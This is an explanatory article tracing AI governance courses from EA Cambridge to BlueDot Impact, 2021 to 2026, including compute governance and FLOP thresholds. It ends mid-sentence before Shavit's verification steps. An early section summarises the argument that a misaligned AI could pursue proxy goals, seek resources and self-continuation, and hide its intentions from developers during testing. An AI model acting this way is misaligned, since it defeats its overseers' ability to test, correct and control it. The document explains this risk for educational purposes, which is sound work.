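# AI governance and policy tracks in AI safety education, 2021 to 2026

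## AI safety courses and the idea of AI governance

AI safety courses introduce newcomers to research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They began in 2021 with technical material on how to build AI systems that do what their makers want. From late 2021, a second track taught AI governance, meaning the laws, norms, institutions and company decisions that shape how AI is developed and used. One governance track, whose successive reading lists are public, started at EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement. Members of the movement try to work out where money and careers do the most good. The track continues at BlueDot Impact, which the people behind the Cambridge course set up in 2022.

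### How the courses work

Participants read for two or three hours a week, then join a video call with a handful of others and a facilitator who knows the subject. They pay nothing. BlueDot Impact's groups now have about eight people and meet for two hours; in 2021, groups had about five people and met for an hour and a half. Many courses finish with a project. AI Safety Fundamentals' 2024–25 *AI Governance Course* had eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by four weeks of project work, at around five hours a week. BlueDot Impact's 2026 course, *Frontier AI Governance*, takes about 40 hours, which participants can complete in six weeks or six days. Other organisers use much the same format. The *Better Futures Fellowship*, for instance, runs five weeks of discussion in groups of four to eight, then four weeks of projects.

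The format grew out of problems with a discussion group that met to talk about a paper or blog post, which in 2020 was the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge. It was unclear whether attendees needed to know machine learning. Regulars had large, random gaps in their knowledge, and keen newcomers did not return. That November, Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind who later joined OpenAI's policy team, and Ngo offered to write a curriculum. Erwan later compared the state of the field to a world with no physics degrees, where a physicist goes around urging people to take up quantum physics.

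Ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried out the curriculum between January and March 2021. Erwan expected about 50 applications for the summer round and got more than 250. Ngo put the cohort at around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, while Erwan's later, fuller count was 168 and 28. *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals*, EA Cambridge's call for facilitators for a third round, offered them £800 each and a choice between an alignment track and a governance track. By 2026, more than 10,000 people had taken BlueDot Impact's courses, including those on biosecurity, according to its *About us* page.

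### The problem the first course taught

Alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems try to do what their developers intend. An aligned system can therefore still fail at what it tries to do. Being very capable does not make a system aligned if it is pursuing something else.

In *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, the 2022 edition of the syllabus, Ngo makes a case for how a developer could end up with a system of the second sort. Developers train a modern AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it towards higher scores, rather than writing goals into it. But it is hard to write a scoring rule that captures what people want from a complicated task, and a system can score highly in ways nobody intended. Ngo calls this reward misspecification.

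Even with a perfect scoring rule, a system could learn the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. The score shapes the system during training, but the system does not use it while carrying out a task. Its behaviour may instead be driven by a proxy that happened to go along with high scores, such as gathering resources. Ngo compares this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced humans who care directly about various proxies for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both would help it achieve that goal. If both problems arose in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with cognitive skills that are useful across a wide range of tasks, it could compete with people for control and have reason to hide this while its developers are still testing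 it.

None of these steps has been proven. An early participant pointed out to Ngo that the required readings on misalignment in a revised syllabus assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question and replaced one of the readings.

The people who did find the argument persuasive formed what can be called the alignment community, made up of researchers, funders and organisations focused on the risk of AI escaping human control. Many of them had links to effective altruism or to the "rationalist" web forums, of which LessWrong is the best known.

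### Why technical work might not be enough

Even if alignment researchers publish a method that works, every developer of dangerous systems has to use it. A company has a reason to skip the method if using it would delay the company by six months and a rival is three months behind. And a system that does what its operator intends is still dangerous when the operator is a dictator. Considerations like these led part of the AI safety community to think about institutions as well as algorithms.

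Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who did most to define the field, put the case about racing in general form in 2020. He argued that when winning a contest trades off against anything else people value, intense competition leads them to sacrifice the other thing. A reader objected that this is often false, because buyers of cars and baby products pay extra for safety and manufacturers advertise it. On this view, competition degrades AI safety only because an unsafe system harms people who didn't buy it, which economists call an externality.

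Dafoe answered that by "safety" he meant the neglected part of it, which does not help a developer win. He described competitive pressure as the slope of a curve that plots a developer's chance of winning against its own investment, with the rival's investment held fixed. If the contest is a lottery, or one side is too far ahead to catch, the curve is flat and extra effort does not improve the odds. When the two sides are nearly even, the curve can be steep, and both move resources from everything else into winning. This can happen even when no outsider is at risk, as in an auction where every bidder pays, including the losers, and the bidders waste money competing with each other. Externalities make the outcome worse. The reply is sound within its scope, but the objector still has a good point about policy, since the case for restraining a race from outside is much stronger when the losses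 fall on people who never entered it.

### Dafoe's research agenda

AI governance was a research field, though barely one, before anyone taught a course in it. Allan Dafoe taught at Yale and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Governing the AI Revolution*, a notice for one of his talks from Stanford's CISAC. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said the institute's governance group had "almost a dozen" people.

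The group's founding document, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), is a long list of questions. It defines the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. In Dafoe's division of labour, technical researchers ask how to build AI, while governance researchers study the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. He groups the questions into three clusters and explains them by analogy with building a city. Studying the "technical landscape" is like finding out what steel costs and how much it can bear. Studying "AI politics" is like asking what developers, residents and businesses each want and how they might avoid harming one another. "Ideal governance" is like the master plan for the city they would build if they could cooperate.

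Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe:

- Totalitarian rule could become very hard to dislodge, with the help of automated lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere.
- Great powers could stumble or be tempted into war, possibly nuclear, if AI gave an advantage to whoever struck first or sped up a crisis beyond human management.
- Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values.
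- Competition could slowly grind away everything people care about, as each actor gives up a little more of its values to keep up.

The alignment course taught only one of the four, the superhuman system with the wrong goals. Dafoe treated all four as externalities that cross borders and generations, and thought the right institutions were "plausibly close" to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them. Without such institutions, he thought, solving these problems might take a technical miracle. Even with the hedge, this is a strong claim, and it shifts much of the difficulty to building the institutions. Nobody in 2018 knew how to build one that could stop a race between great powers, and the agenda lists this as an open question.

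The document clearly shows the field's debt to the alignment community. Dafoe explained that he focused on extreme risks because he was writing for people who prioritise extreme stakes, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community", and that this did not imply that he thought such risks were likely. The people he thanked included Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, all known for work on the safety of advanced AI. He cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave machines about a 10 per cent chance of outperforming all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about a 25 per cent chance within two, but he cautioned in a footnote against treating these forecasts as especially reliable.

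He also warned that getting up to speed in such a new field could take several months, a problem that courses later tried to address. Course organisers assigned the agenda's *International Security* and *AI Ideal Governance* sections as a reading for week 4 of the governance course. One participant in the summer of 2021 complained that the agenda seemed to repeat intuitions and open questions rather than provide the knowledge they had hoped for. A research agenda is a list of open questions, however, and the field had little other material to assign in 2021.

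People still use the term "AI governance" to mean different things. Dafoe (2022), in the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, widened it to cover the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, as well as the policy and research efforts to make this go well. A sceptical reader of his earlier work had guessed that the term just meant all the non-technical work on AI risk, and another respondent accepted this as a favourite definition. Businesses use the term for their internal rules on AI tools. BlueDot Impact tells applicants that its course covers the policy and institutional decisions that shape frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, rather than these internal rules.

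### Accident, misuse and structure

People who worried about AI used to sort its dangers into two categories, accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives the usual definitions: an accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse is harm from a person who uses a system maliciously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structure as a further category because, according to GovAI's summary of the same title, some dangers fit neither of the first two. For example, AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence without any system malfunctioning or anyone using it maliciously.

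In 2020 Dafoe illustrated structural risk with the combustion engine, which helped bring about urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to blame any of these on one negligent or wicked person. With an accident or a misuse, somebody close to the harm could usually have prevented it by being more careful or better motivated, so a rule can target that person. With a structural risk, everyone involved may be behaving reasonably given what the others are doing, so a remedy has to change the incentives, which takes treaties, markets, or some authority over all the parties.

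Real cases often fit more than one category. If a company rushes a faulty system to market because a competitor is about to release one, the result is an accident with a structural cause. One writer who had used the scheme later decided that it mostly added confusing abstraction, and that it was enough to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence and bad incentives, often all at once. That seems right as advice about diagnosis, but the scheme has held up well as a checklist, and official documents still divide the subject in a similar way. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control under malfunctions. Systemic risks are only loosely related to Dafoe's structural risks, since Australia's Department of Industry,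 Science and Resources gives the labour market as its example of the systemic kind.

How much structure matters depends on what one expects AI to be like. In 2020, Dafoe distinguished three pictures. In the first, a single machine far cleverer than people arrives, perhaps suddenly, so it makes sense to concentrate on the few laboratories that might build it. In the second, there is an ecology of AI systems, many of them more like services than agents. In the third, AI is a general-purpose technology like steam or electricity, which shifts wages, military power and the cost of surveillance without any machine taking over. The more weight someone puts on the second and third pictures, the more existing law, economics and diplomacy matter, and the more kinds of expert the field needs.

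Dafoe concluded from this that most of the value of governance research, he guessed about 80 per cent, lay outside the findings, in things like expertise, credibility, networks and the training of junior people. He based this view on the attempt to control nuclear weapons after 1945. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped others to see the danger coming, but no plan written in advance could have anticipated the bargaining, espionage and personalities of 1946. It mattered more to have competent people with access to those in power. Dafoe's estimate has no data behind it, but even half that figure would be a reason to run courses.

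### A map of the field, and two questions

By 2023 the literature had grown enough to need a guide, and *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) sorted it into three lines of work. Problem-clarifying research covers how soon advanced AI might arrive, who is likely to build it, and what can be learned from earlier technologies. Option-identifying research covers the actors who could make a difference, the levers they hold, and the ways others might influence them. Prescriptive work recommends particular policies. On international control of AI, for example, a historian who studies why the Baruch Plan for world control of nuclear weapons failed is clarifying the problem, a lawyer who works out what an inspection regime could do is identifying an option, and someone who drafts the charter of a new international agency is making a proposal.

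Maas found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. He guessed that the review covered at most 70 per cent of the research, partly because so much of it was unpublished. He also noted that people's views on the basic facts, such as how hard alignment is or how fast AI will progress, determine which policies look sensible to them. A governance reading list that recommends a policy therefore depends on some view of the danger, whether or not it includes arguments for that view.

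Maas also deliberately included work by people with no particular interest in advanced AI, and studies of aviation safety, arms control and genetically modified crops, wherever the field had drawn on them or could. A newcomer who meets these ideas in an AI safety course could easily assume that they came from the alignment community.

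## From three replacement weeks to a six-unit course

Governance began as the last reading week of the alignment course. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), posted in October for a round starting the following January, sets out seven weeks of required reading. The first six cover what general intelligence might be, how an AI system could end up with the wrong goals, and how researchers might train or inspect one. The seventh has four readings on governance, which take about two hours in total. Nearly half of that time is for Bostrom's paper on the chance that some future invention turns out to be catastrophic.

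The organisers also hoped to run a governance track, which they expected to suit people from a wider range of academic backgrounds. Applicants could say whether they preferred it. When a reader asked what the track would contain, an organiser replied with a rough reading list to replace weeks 5 to 7. Week 7 already covered governance, so the plan would have added only two weeks of it, in place of two weeks on technical research. Everyone would still have spent the first four weeks on alignment.

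By 29 November the organisers had replaced this plan with a full governance curriculum, and the track had become a separate programme. The table compares the October plan with the later versions whose unit titles survive.

| Unit or week | October 2021 plan | 2023 course | 2024–25 course | 2026 course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 weeks, then a project | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 6 days or 6 weeks |
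| 0 | Introduction to machine learning (optional) | | | |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Introduction to Machine Learning | How AI Systems Work | State of Play at the Frontier |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Introduction to potential catastrophic risks from AI | The Promise and Perils of AI | Power, Windows, and Dependencies |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Challenges in achieving AI safety | Foundations of AI Governance | The Proposal Landscape |
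| 4 | Learning from humans | AI standards and regulations | The AI Policy Toolkit | Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit |
| 5 | Governance, replacing "Decomposing tasks for outer alignment" | Closing regulatory gaps through non-proliferation | How AI is Governed Today | Contested Questions in AI Governance |
| 6 | Governance, replacing "Other paradigms for safety work" | Closing regulatory gaps through international agreements | Governance at Frontier AI Companies | Finding Your Leverage Point |
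| 7 | Governance, replacing the single week "AI governance" | Additional proposals | Proposals to Govern AI | |
| 8 | Projects | Career Advice | Contributing to AI Governance | |
| 9 | | Projects | Project phase (weeks 9–12) | |

### The 2021 programme

The new programme was named after its launch post, *AI Governance Fundamentals*. It ran online for 11 weeks at two to four hours a week, with eight weeks of readings and group discussions, some talks, and a four-week capstone project. The two phases add up to 12 weeks, so they presumably overlapped. The stated aim was to teach people efficiently about the governance of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

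The organisers built the course because they thought nobody offered an introduction that could take many people at once and still give them breadth, depth, context, accountability and information about careers. They thought even a few of these were hard to find together. The material available at the time supports their view. One reading-group syllabus from about 2021, compiled from several older lists, had sessions on forecasting, China, near-term versus long-term concerns and American public opinion, and ended with a note that the rest was in flux.

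In a list of curricula, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) described the governance curriculum as an efficient way to gain the foundations for research or policy work. A group that worked through it called it beginner-friendly and said it favoured short readings. An organiser at AI Safety Fundamentals guessed that they would run the programme at least once a year, but did not want to commit before seeing how the first round went.

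The original reading list is lost. The organiser who wrote the launch post later deleted it as largely outdated and left a link to the newest version, and no archived copy has turned up. A syllabus by CUEA, Columbia University's effective altruism group, links to the curriculum on EA Cambridge's website but doesn't reproduce it. The week 4 reading from Dafoe's research agenda may come from the original list, since in 2023 the agenda came in week 7, but this is too little evidence to reconstruct the syllabus.

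### The 2023 course

By its next major version, the course had moved to BlueDot Impact, which its founders had created to focus solely on courses.

BlueDot Impact (2023) announced the new round in June, to run from July to September. It lasted 12 weeks, with eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by four of project work, at around five hours a week. Participants read the material for up to two hours, discussed it for an hour and a half, and could question an expert for about another hour. The whole course took about 60 hours, compared with between 22 and 44 for the 2021 programme.

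The organisers had three kinds of applicant in mind: people with policy experience, people with a technical background who wanted to use it in governance, and students or others early in their careers. They expected at least a quarter of participants to fit none of these descriptions. They grouped participants by how much they already knew about policy, whereas the alignment course had grouped its participants by their knowledge of machine learning and safety.

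In the same announcement, the organisers said they had renamed their website from "AGI Safety Fundamentals" to "AI Safety Fundamentals". They promised to publish their reasons within a week, but no such explanation has been found. One of BlueDot's founders later recalled an early objection that a course about AGI would advertise the idea and inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The founder did not link this objection to the name change, and thought it mattered much less after the release of ChatGPT, when AGI was in the news anyway. By 2025 the organisers were willing to use the term again and were planning a course called *AGI Strategy*.

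BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* (2023) gives the aim as understanding a range of agendas in the field and making an informed decision about what to do next. Subject experts developed the syllabus, with input from Ben Garfinkel, Haydn Belfield and Claire Boine, among others. Their eight weeks form a single argument:

1. Advanced AI threatens catastrophe, through systems in conflict with human interests, AI-assisted bioterrorism, or wars that AI makes worse.
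2. Standards and regulations could reduce the danger from frontier AI, but only in countries that adopt them.
3. A coalition of cautious countries could deal with the rest by staying ahead of them, through export controls on hardware, for instance, and using its lead to reduce the risks.
4. The coalition could also grow, through treaties that let countries check on one another without exposing their secrets.

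The two weeks with "closing regulatory gaps" in their titles covered the last two steps. Topics that did not fit the argument went into a week of "additional proposals", which covered the internal governance of AI companies, measures against misuse, slowing AI down immediately, and an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. The final week of reading was about careers. Building the course around an argument is a clear way to teach, because each week answers a problem that the previous one raised, but a participant who doubts the first step has less reason to care about the later ones.

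*AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), a participant's list of the readings, gives the time needed for each week. Machine learning took 100 minutes and the two weeks on risk took 80 minutes each. These three weeks came before the material on governance and made up 260 of the 695 minutes of core reading, or 37 per cent. Much of this material came from the alignment course. Its optional introduction to machine learning became a full week of the governance course, with the same short text by Ngo and two videos about neural networks. A reading on how AI systems exploit badly written goals came from its second week.

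Of the 40 core readings on the participant's list, 19 date from 2023 itself, including all four in the week on standards and regulations. BlueDot Impact is credited as the author of ten of the 40, including introductions to AI chips and to safety standards and a set of historical case studies. The founder who recalled the objection about AGI said the team wrote such texts because, when designing a syllabus, it often found that no paper explained the idea it wanted to teach.

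For the project phase, the same participant chose a track on building up the field, which had two more weeks of readings, including lessons from public health and a guide for charitable funders.

### The 2024–25 course

The next syllabus no longer followed a single argument. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2024)* (2024) and *AI Governance (2024-2025)* (2024) share the same eight unit titles, so the outline seems to have held for both years. The format stayed almost the same, but live sessions grew from 90 minutes to two hours.

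The course still began with how AI works. The two weeks on risk shrank to one unit that also covered AI's benefits. No title in the 2023 course had suggested a case for building these systems. The resources in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* take two hours and 20 minutes and include introductions to AI's risks and to alignment, as well as *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about how much good AI could do.

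The course used the space for existing institutions. New units covered the foundations of governance, the tools available to policymakers and how AI is governed today. The internal rules of AI companies, one of several items in the "additional proposals" of 2023, got their own unit. Non-proliferation and international agreements lost their separate weeks, though they may well have been covered in other units. Proposals for new arrangements came in unit 7, after participants had seen what governments and companies already do.

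The intended audience moved in the same direction. AI Safety Fundamentals listed policymakers first, then policy researchers in universities and institutes, then people with technical backgrounds who wanted to contribute to governance. The list no longer included students and people early in their careers, whom the 2023 announcement had named, although the organisers still expected a quarter of participants to come from outside it. They directed elsewhere any businesses that wanted advice on using AI safely and anyone who wanted to learn programming or alignment research. The course's stated purpose was to cover a range of policy levers for steering AI development and to give participants a framework for judging future proposals. Experts at the University of Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI helped to design the material. Rounds were due to start in April and August 2024,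 then roughly every three or four months.

Nobody seems to have published a reason for this redesign. The course page mentions how quickly ChatGPT gained 100 million users, but only as a reason to think about governance in general, so it is weak evidence for what caused a particular change in the syllabus. The organisers' descriptions can also mislead. BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025) lists April 2025 as its last update, but its summary, which covers standards, regulations and "foreign policy approaches", is almost unchanged from 2023.

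### The five-day version

In early 2025 the organisers also offered a compressed course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track*, which covered an adapted version of the same curriculum in five days, Monday to Friday, and had no project. It ran six times in seven weeks, with the first round starting on 13 January and the last on 24 February. The advertised commitment was around 15 hours, although two hours of study and an hour and a half of discussion each day add up to 17.5.

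The organisers aimed it at policy professionals who had to learn the subject quickly, perhaps because they faced unexpected questions about AI in their own area. It was also for technical professionals changing career and students who had already studied some form of governance. It was meant to cover the policies of leading laboratories and governments, and then the main debates.

To fit this into a week, the organisers cut the introductory material. Applicants had to have taken a separate course, *Intro to Transformative AI*, or already know its contents, which were the basics of machine learning and the possible benefits and risks of AI. They also had to understand the basics of how governments work, and the organisers suggested that anyone unsure how a bill becomes a law should look elsewhere. Participants in the 12-week course had begun by working through the case for worrying about AI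 together, whereas those on the fast track had already met it elsewhere.

### The rebuild after o3

The next redesign is the only one for which the organisers named an outside cause. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. BlueDot Impact (2025) wrote that o3's results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning had surprised even experts. The organisers reviewed their courses and decided that they "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming".

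They then interviewed more than 50 people working on AI safety. They asked how soon dangerous capabilities might arrive, how much it would cost to keep the systems under control, how quickly the capabilities would spread to malicious users, whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. People who worried most about malicious users tended towards central government control over the training and release of AI, while those who worried most about concentrated power suggested leaving training fully decentralised and making society more resilient.

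The organisers' response was "defence in depth", the principle behind the multiple safety systems of nuclear reactors. It means building several independent layers of protection, so that when one fails the others still hold. Their five layers were for society to prevent the training of dangerous models, detect what models can do, constrain their actions, withstand the harm that gets through, and adapt to the economic and social changes. They argued that governance has a part in all five.

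Organising the courses by layer makes sense because nobody knows which safeguards will work, but it does less to settle the disagreement in the interviews. The layers are not fully independent politically, because people worried about concentrated power fear a government strong enough to prevent dangerous training. The organisers accepted that people would argue fiercely about where to set the threshold for danger in each layer, but held that the debate should be about how thick to make each layer, not whether to have it. Some of the people they interviewed probably did want to remove one of the layers.

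In the planned set of courses, *AI Governance* became one of four foundational tracks, intended for policymakers at corporate, national and international level. *AGI Strategy* was for leaders and entrepreneurs, *Technical AI Safety* for machine-learning engineers, and *Defensive Engineering* for people building systems to protect society. The organisers began recruiting specialists to run the tracks, starting with governance, and hoped to launch the first courses in late 2025. They also moved everything onto one website, replacing the separate AI Safety Fundamentals site a few years after its name had changed from "AGI" to "AI". BlueDot Impact explained that keeping separate sites divided its technical resources.

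In December 2025 BlueDot Impact was advertising *AI Governance* as a course of less than 30 hours, half the length of the 12-week version. It was for policy professionals from government, think tanks or law, technologists moving into policy, and researchers who wanted to build a portfolio. They would learn to analyse risks, understand regulatory tools and design their own policies.

### The 2026 course

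By June 2026 the course had a new name, *Frontier AI Governance*, and six units. BlueDot Impact still described it in July as a 25-hour course, but by November gave its length as 40 hours, which allows for four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour discussion in each unit. Either the course grew over the summer or the July description was out of date.

The change of name may be related to who was applying. BlueDot Impact reported turning down about 75 per cent of applicants, mostly people who the organisers thought had picked the wrong course. Some wanted to help a company comply with the EU's AI Act, and others wanted to study bias in hiring software. The organisers said the guiding question was how to govern systems that might be smarter than humans within a few years. They wanted people who were already working on this and could name a specific gap in their knowledge, and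 they called the course part of a pipeline into the institutions that govern frontier AI. That aim is much narrower than the one in 2021, which was to give newcomers an efficient way in.

How much applicants need to know beforehand is less clear. In that article, the organisers called *AGI Strategy* a prerequisite but said that completing it did not guarantee a place. They only recommended it in the July description, and by November the course page listed no prerequisite course, only advice to have some familiarity with what AI can do and the risks it poses. In any case, the course no longer includes an introduction to machine learning or a general introduction to risk. People who need them can take *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course on the incentives and dangers of AI development.

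The first unit in BlueDot Impact's outline replaces this groundwork with judging evidence. Participants look at METR and Epoch AI, two organisations that study what AI models can do, and at the "system card", a document in which a developer reports how it tested a new model. In the unit's *Exercise*, they write a 250-word briefing on a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The briefing covers what happened and what METR's investigation could and could not establish. Participants also use the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to judge whether the company had learned from the incident. The unit will date quickly, but it lets participants practise a task that a government adviser might face.

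In the second unit participants map the field, and in the third they compare rival visions of success and argue against their own views. The fourth unit returns to risk, with two hours and 20 minutes on the "intelligence explosion", the possibility that AI speeds up AI research so much that nobody can keep up with its progress. Participants then spend 80 minutes on other ways to frame the debate and an hour on an exercise about governing under those conditions. The 2023 course opened with the dangers and then covered solutions. In this version, participants spend three units on evidence, institutions and proposals before considering whether any of these would survive very rapid change.

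The fifth unit offers five contested questions, and participants take at least an initial position on one. Material is finished for two of them, which ask what to do as models that anyone can download become more capable and whether anybody should slow frontier development. The organisers have marked the other three as work in progress: the prospects for international governance, how much direct control governments should have over AGI, and the geopolitics of capabilities that can be used for both protection and catastrophic harm. International governance had two full weeks in 2023. The course still includes material on Britain, the EU and China, though it draws heavily on American examples, and the proposals in the third unit may include international plans. Even so, a participant in 2026 could easily finish the course understanding how to read a company's safety claims better than how two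 governments might reach an agreement.

The last unit replaces the career weeks of the earlier courses. In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, participants write several pages about what they now believe, how confident they are, and what they should do given who they are. No four-week project follows. The organisers expect participants to do that work on their own and offer grants to some of them. When they apply, applicants need a plan for this work that is more specific than "apply for fellowships".

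## Compute governance: chips and training runs as a point of control

The 2023 course opened with *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), which Ben Buchanan of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote for people who work in national security. He summed up modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called data, algorithms and computing power the "AI triad" and illustrated it with GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They designed an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict the next word in a sentence. Then they ran it for days on powerful computers, which adjusted the numbers to fit the text.

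A government could try to influence AI through any part of the triad. Compute governance works through computing power, or "compute", because anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and while one person is using its full capacity, nobody else can use it.

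### Why chips are easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute governance. Its 19 authors included Richard Ngo, who wrote the first alignment curriculum, and Haydn Belfield, who advised on the 2023 course. The paper gives four reasons for choosing chips as the point of control.

Large collections of chips are detectable because a frontier training run takes thousands of them, usually in a data centre with its own cooling and a very large power supply. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds them can cut off a user, if necessary by disconnecting the power. They can be counted, and their speed, memory and connections can be measured, whereas nobody has a good way to measure talent.

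The last reason is the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Other countries are trying to catch up but have a long way to go. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a large Huawei data centre, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

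Participants in the 2023 course met this argument before the paper came out, in BlueDot Impact's *Primer on AI Chips*, a week 5 reading that took its structure from a draft of the paper. The primer argued that governments can probably regulate frontier AI because it needs large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can probably regulate. It compared AI with nuclear reactors and chemical agents, whose ingredients governments control, rather than with cars, which they mostly regulate at the point of use.

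It is much easier to intervene before an AI model exists than to regulate its use, though one could argue that governments should do both. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A finished model is also just a file. Once thieves copy it or its developer publishes it, no regulator can find every copy.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

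Sastry and colleagues describe three things a government could do with control over compute.

Compute could give regulators visibility, meaning knowledge of who is building which AI systems. Cloud companies, which rent out most of the chips used for AI development, could check their customers' identities and report very large jobs. An international registry could record every sale of an advanced chip. Regulators could also learn something about how chips are being used without reading anyone's data. For example, a cluster that serves customers has constant internet traffic, while one that is training a model mostly reads files stored nearby.

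Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government could subsidise it for universities or safety research, or several countries could pool their chips in a joint laboratory. The most ambitious version is a reserve that buys chips and releases them faster or slower to change the pace of AI progress, somewhat as a central bank manages money. The authors point out that societies rarely trust policymakers with that kind of power over a whole technical field.

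Enforcement would rely on rules built into the hardware. Manufacturers could design chips that connect at full speed to only a limited number of others, to prevent anyone from assembling them into a giant cluster. A chip could carry a digital licence and slow down or stop when the licence expired. For the riskiest training runs, several parties could share a start switch that works only when all of them sign, as has been done with locks on nuclear weapons.

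These ideas are at very different stages. Reporting rules need little new technology, while the paper's authors call hardware enforcement "highly speculative". They also disagreed about which of the ideas, if any, would be desirable. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for general readers by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, adds that several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI and says it is healthy to suspect bias as a result.

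### How much compute is a lot?

A rule about large training runs has to state how large. Regulators count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For a language model, a standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of six comes from the number of operations each parameter takes part in per token. There is roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations when the training algorithm calculates how to correct it.

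Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. Chinchilla's training compute was about 1/17 of the European threshold and 1/170 of the American one.

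An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At an assumed 40 per cent of peak speed, each chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 chips. At 30 per cent, it would need about 39,000. The table applies the same assumptions to the compute estimates for other models in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024). The last column gives the number of H100s needed to train each model in 100 days, whatever chips the developers used.

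| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 170 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 14,500 |
| Former US threshold | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |

Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters as Chinchilla but took over ten times the compute, because Meta trained it on far more text. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only in the sense that it gives the best model for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, since it will be cheaper to run. A threshold based on FLOP would capture this extra training, which a threshold based on parameters would miss.

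A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have been extraordinary in 2023, but it no longer requires an unusual share of the world's chips. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, enough for almost 70 such runs at once.

There is no agreement on where to set a threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four give figures, and they would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest limit would have ruled out Llama 3 70B, while the highest would have allowed every model in the table.

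Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, avoid some of this problem by using compute only as a first filter to identify which models a regulator should examine. Tests of what a model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs. Compute works as a filter because a company can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it, and it tracks cost, so small developers are mostly left alone. They accept that compute is a crude measure of danger.

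### Shavit's plan for checking a training run

A threshold does little good if a company or a rival government can secretly ignore it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a core reading in week 6 of the 2023 course, worked out how inspectors might check. Looking at a data centre from outside isn't enough, since a harmless model and a dangerous one can run on identical hardware. Shavit's plan has five steps:

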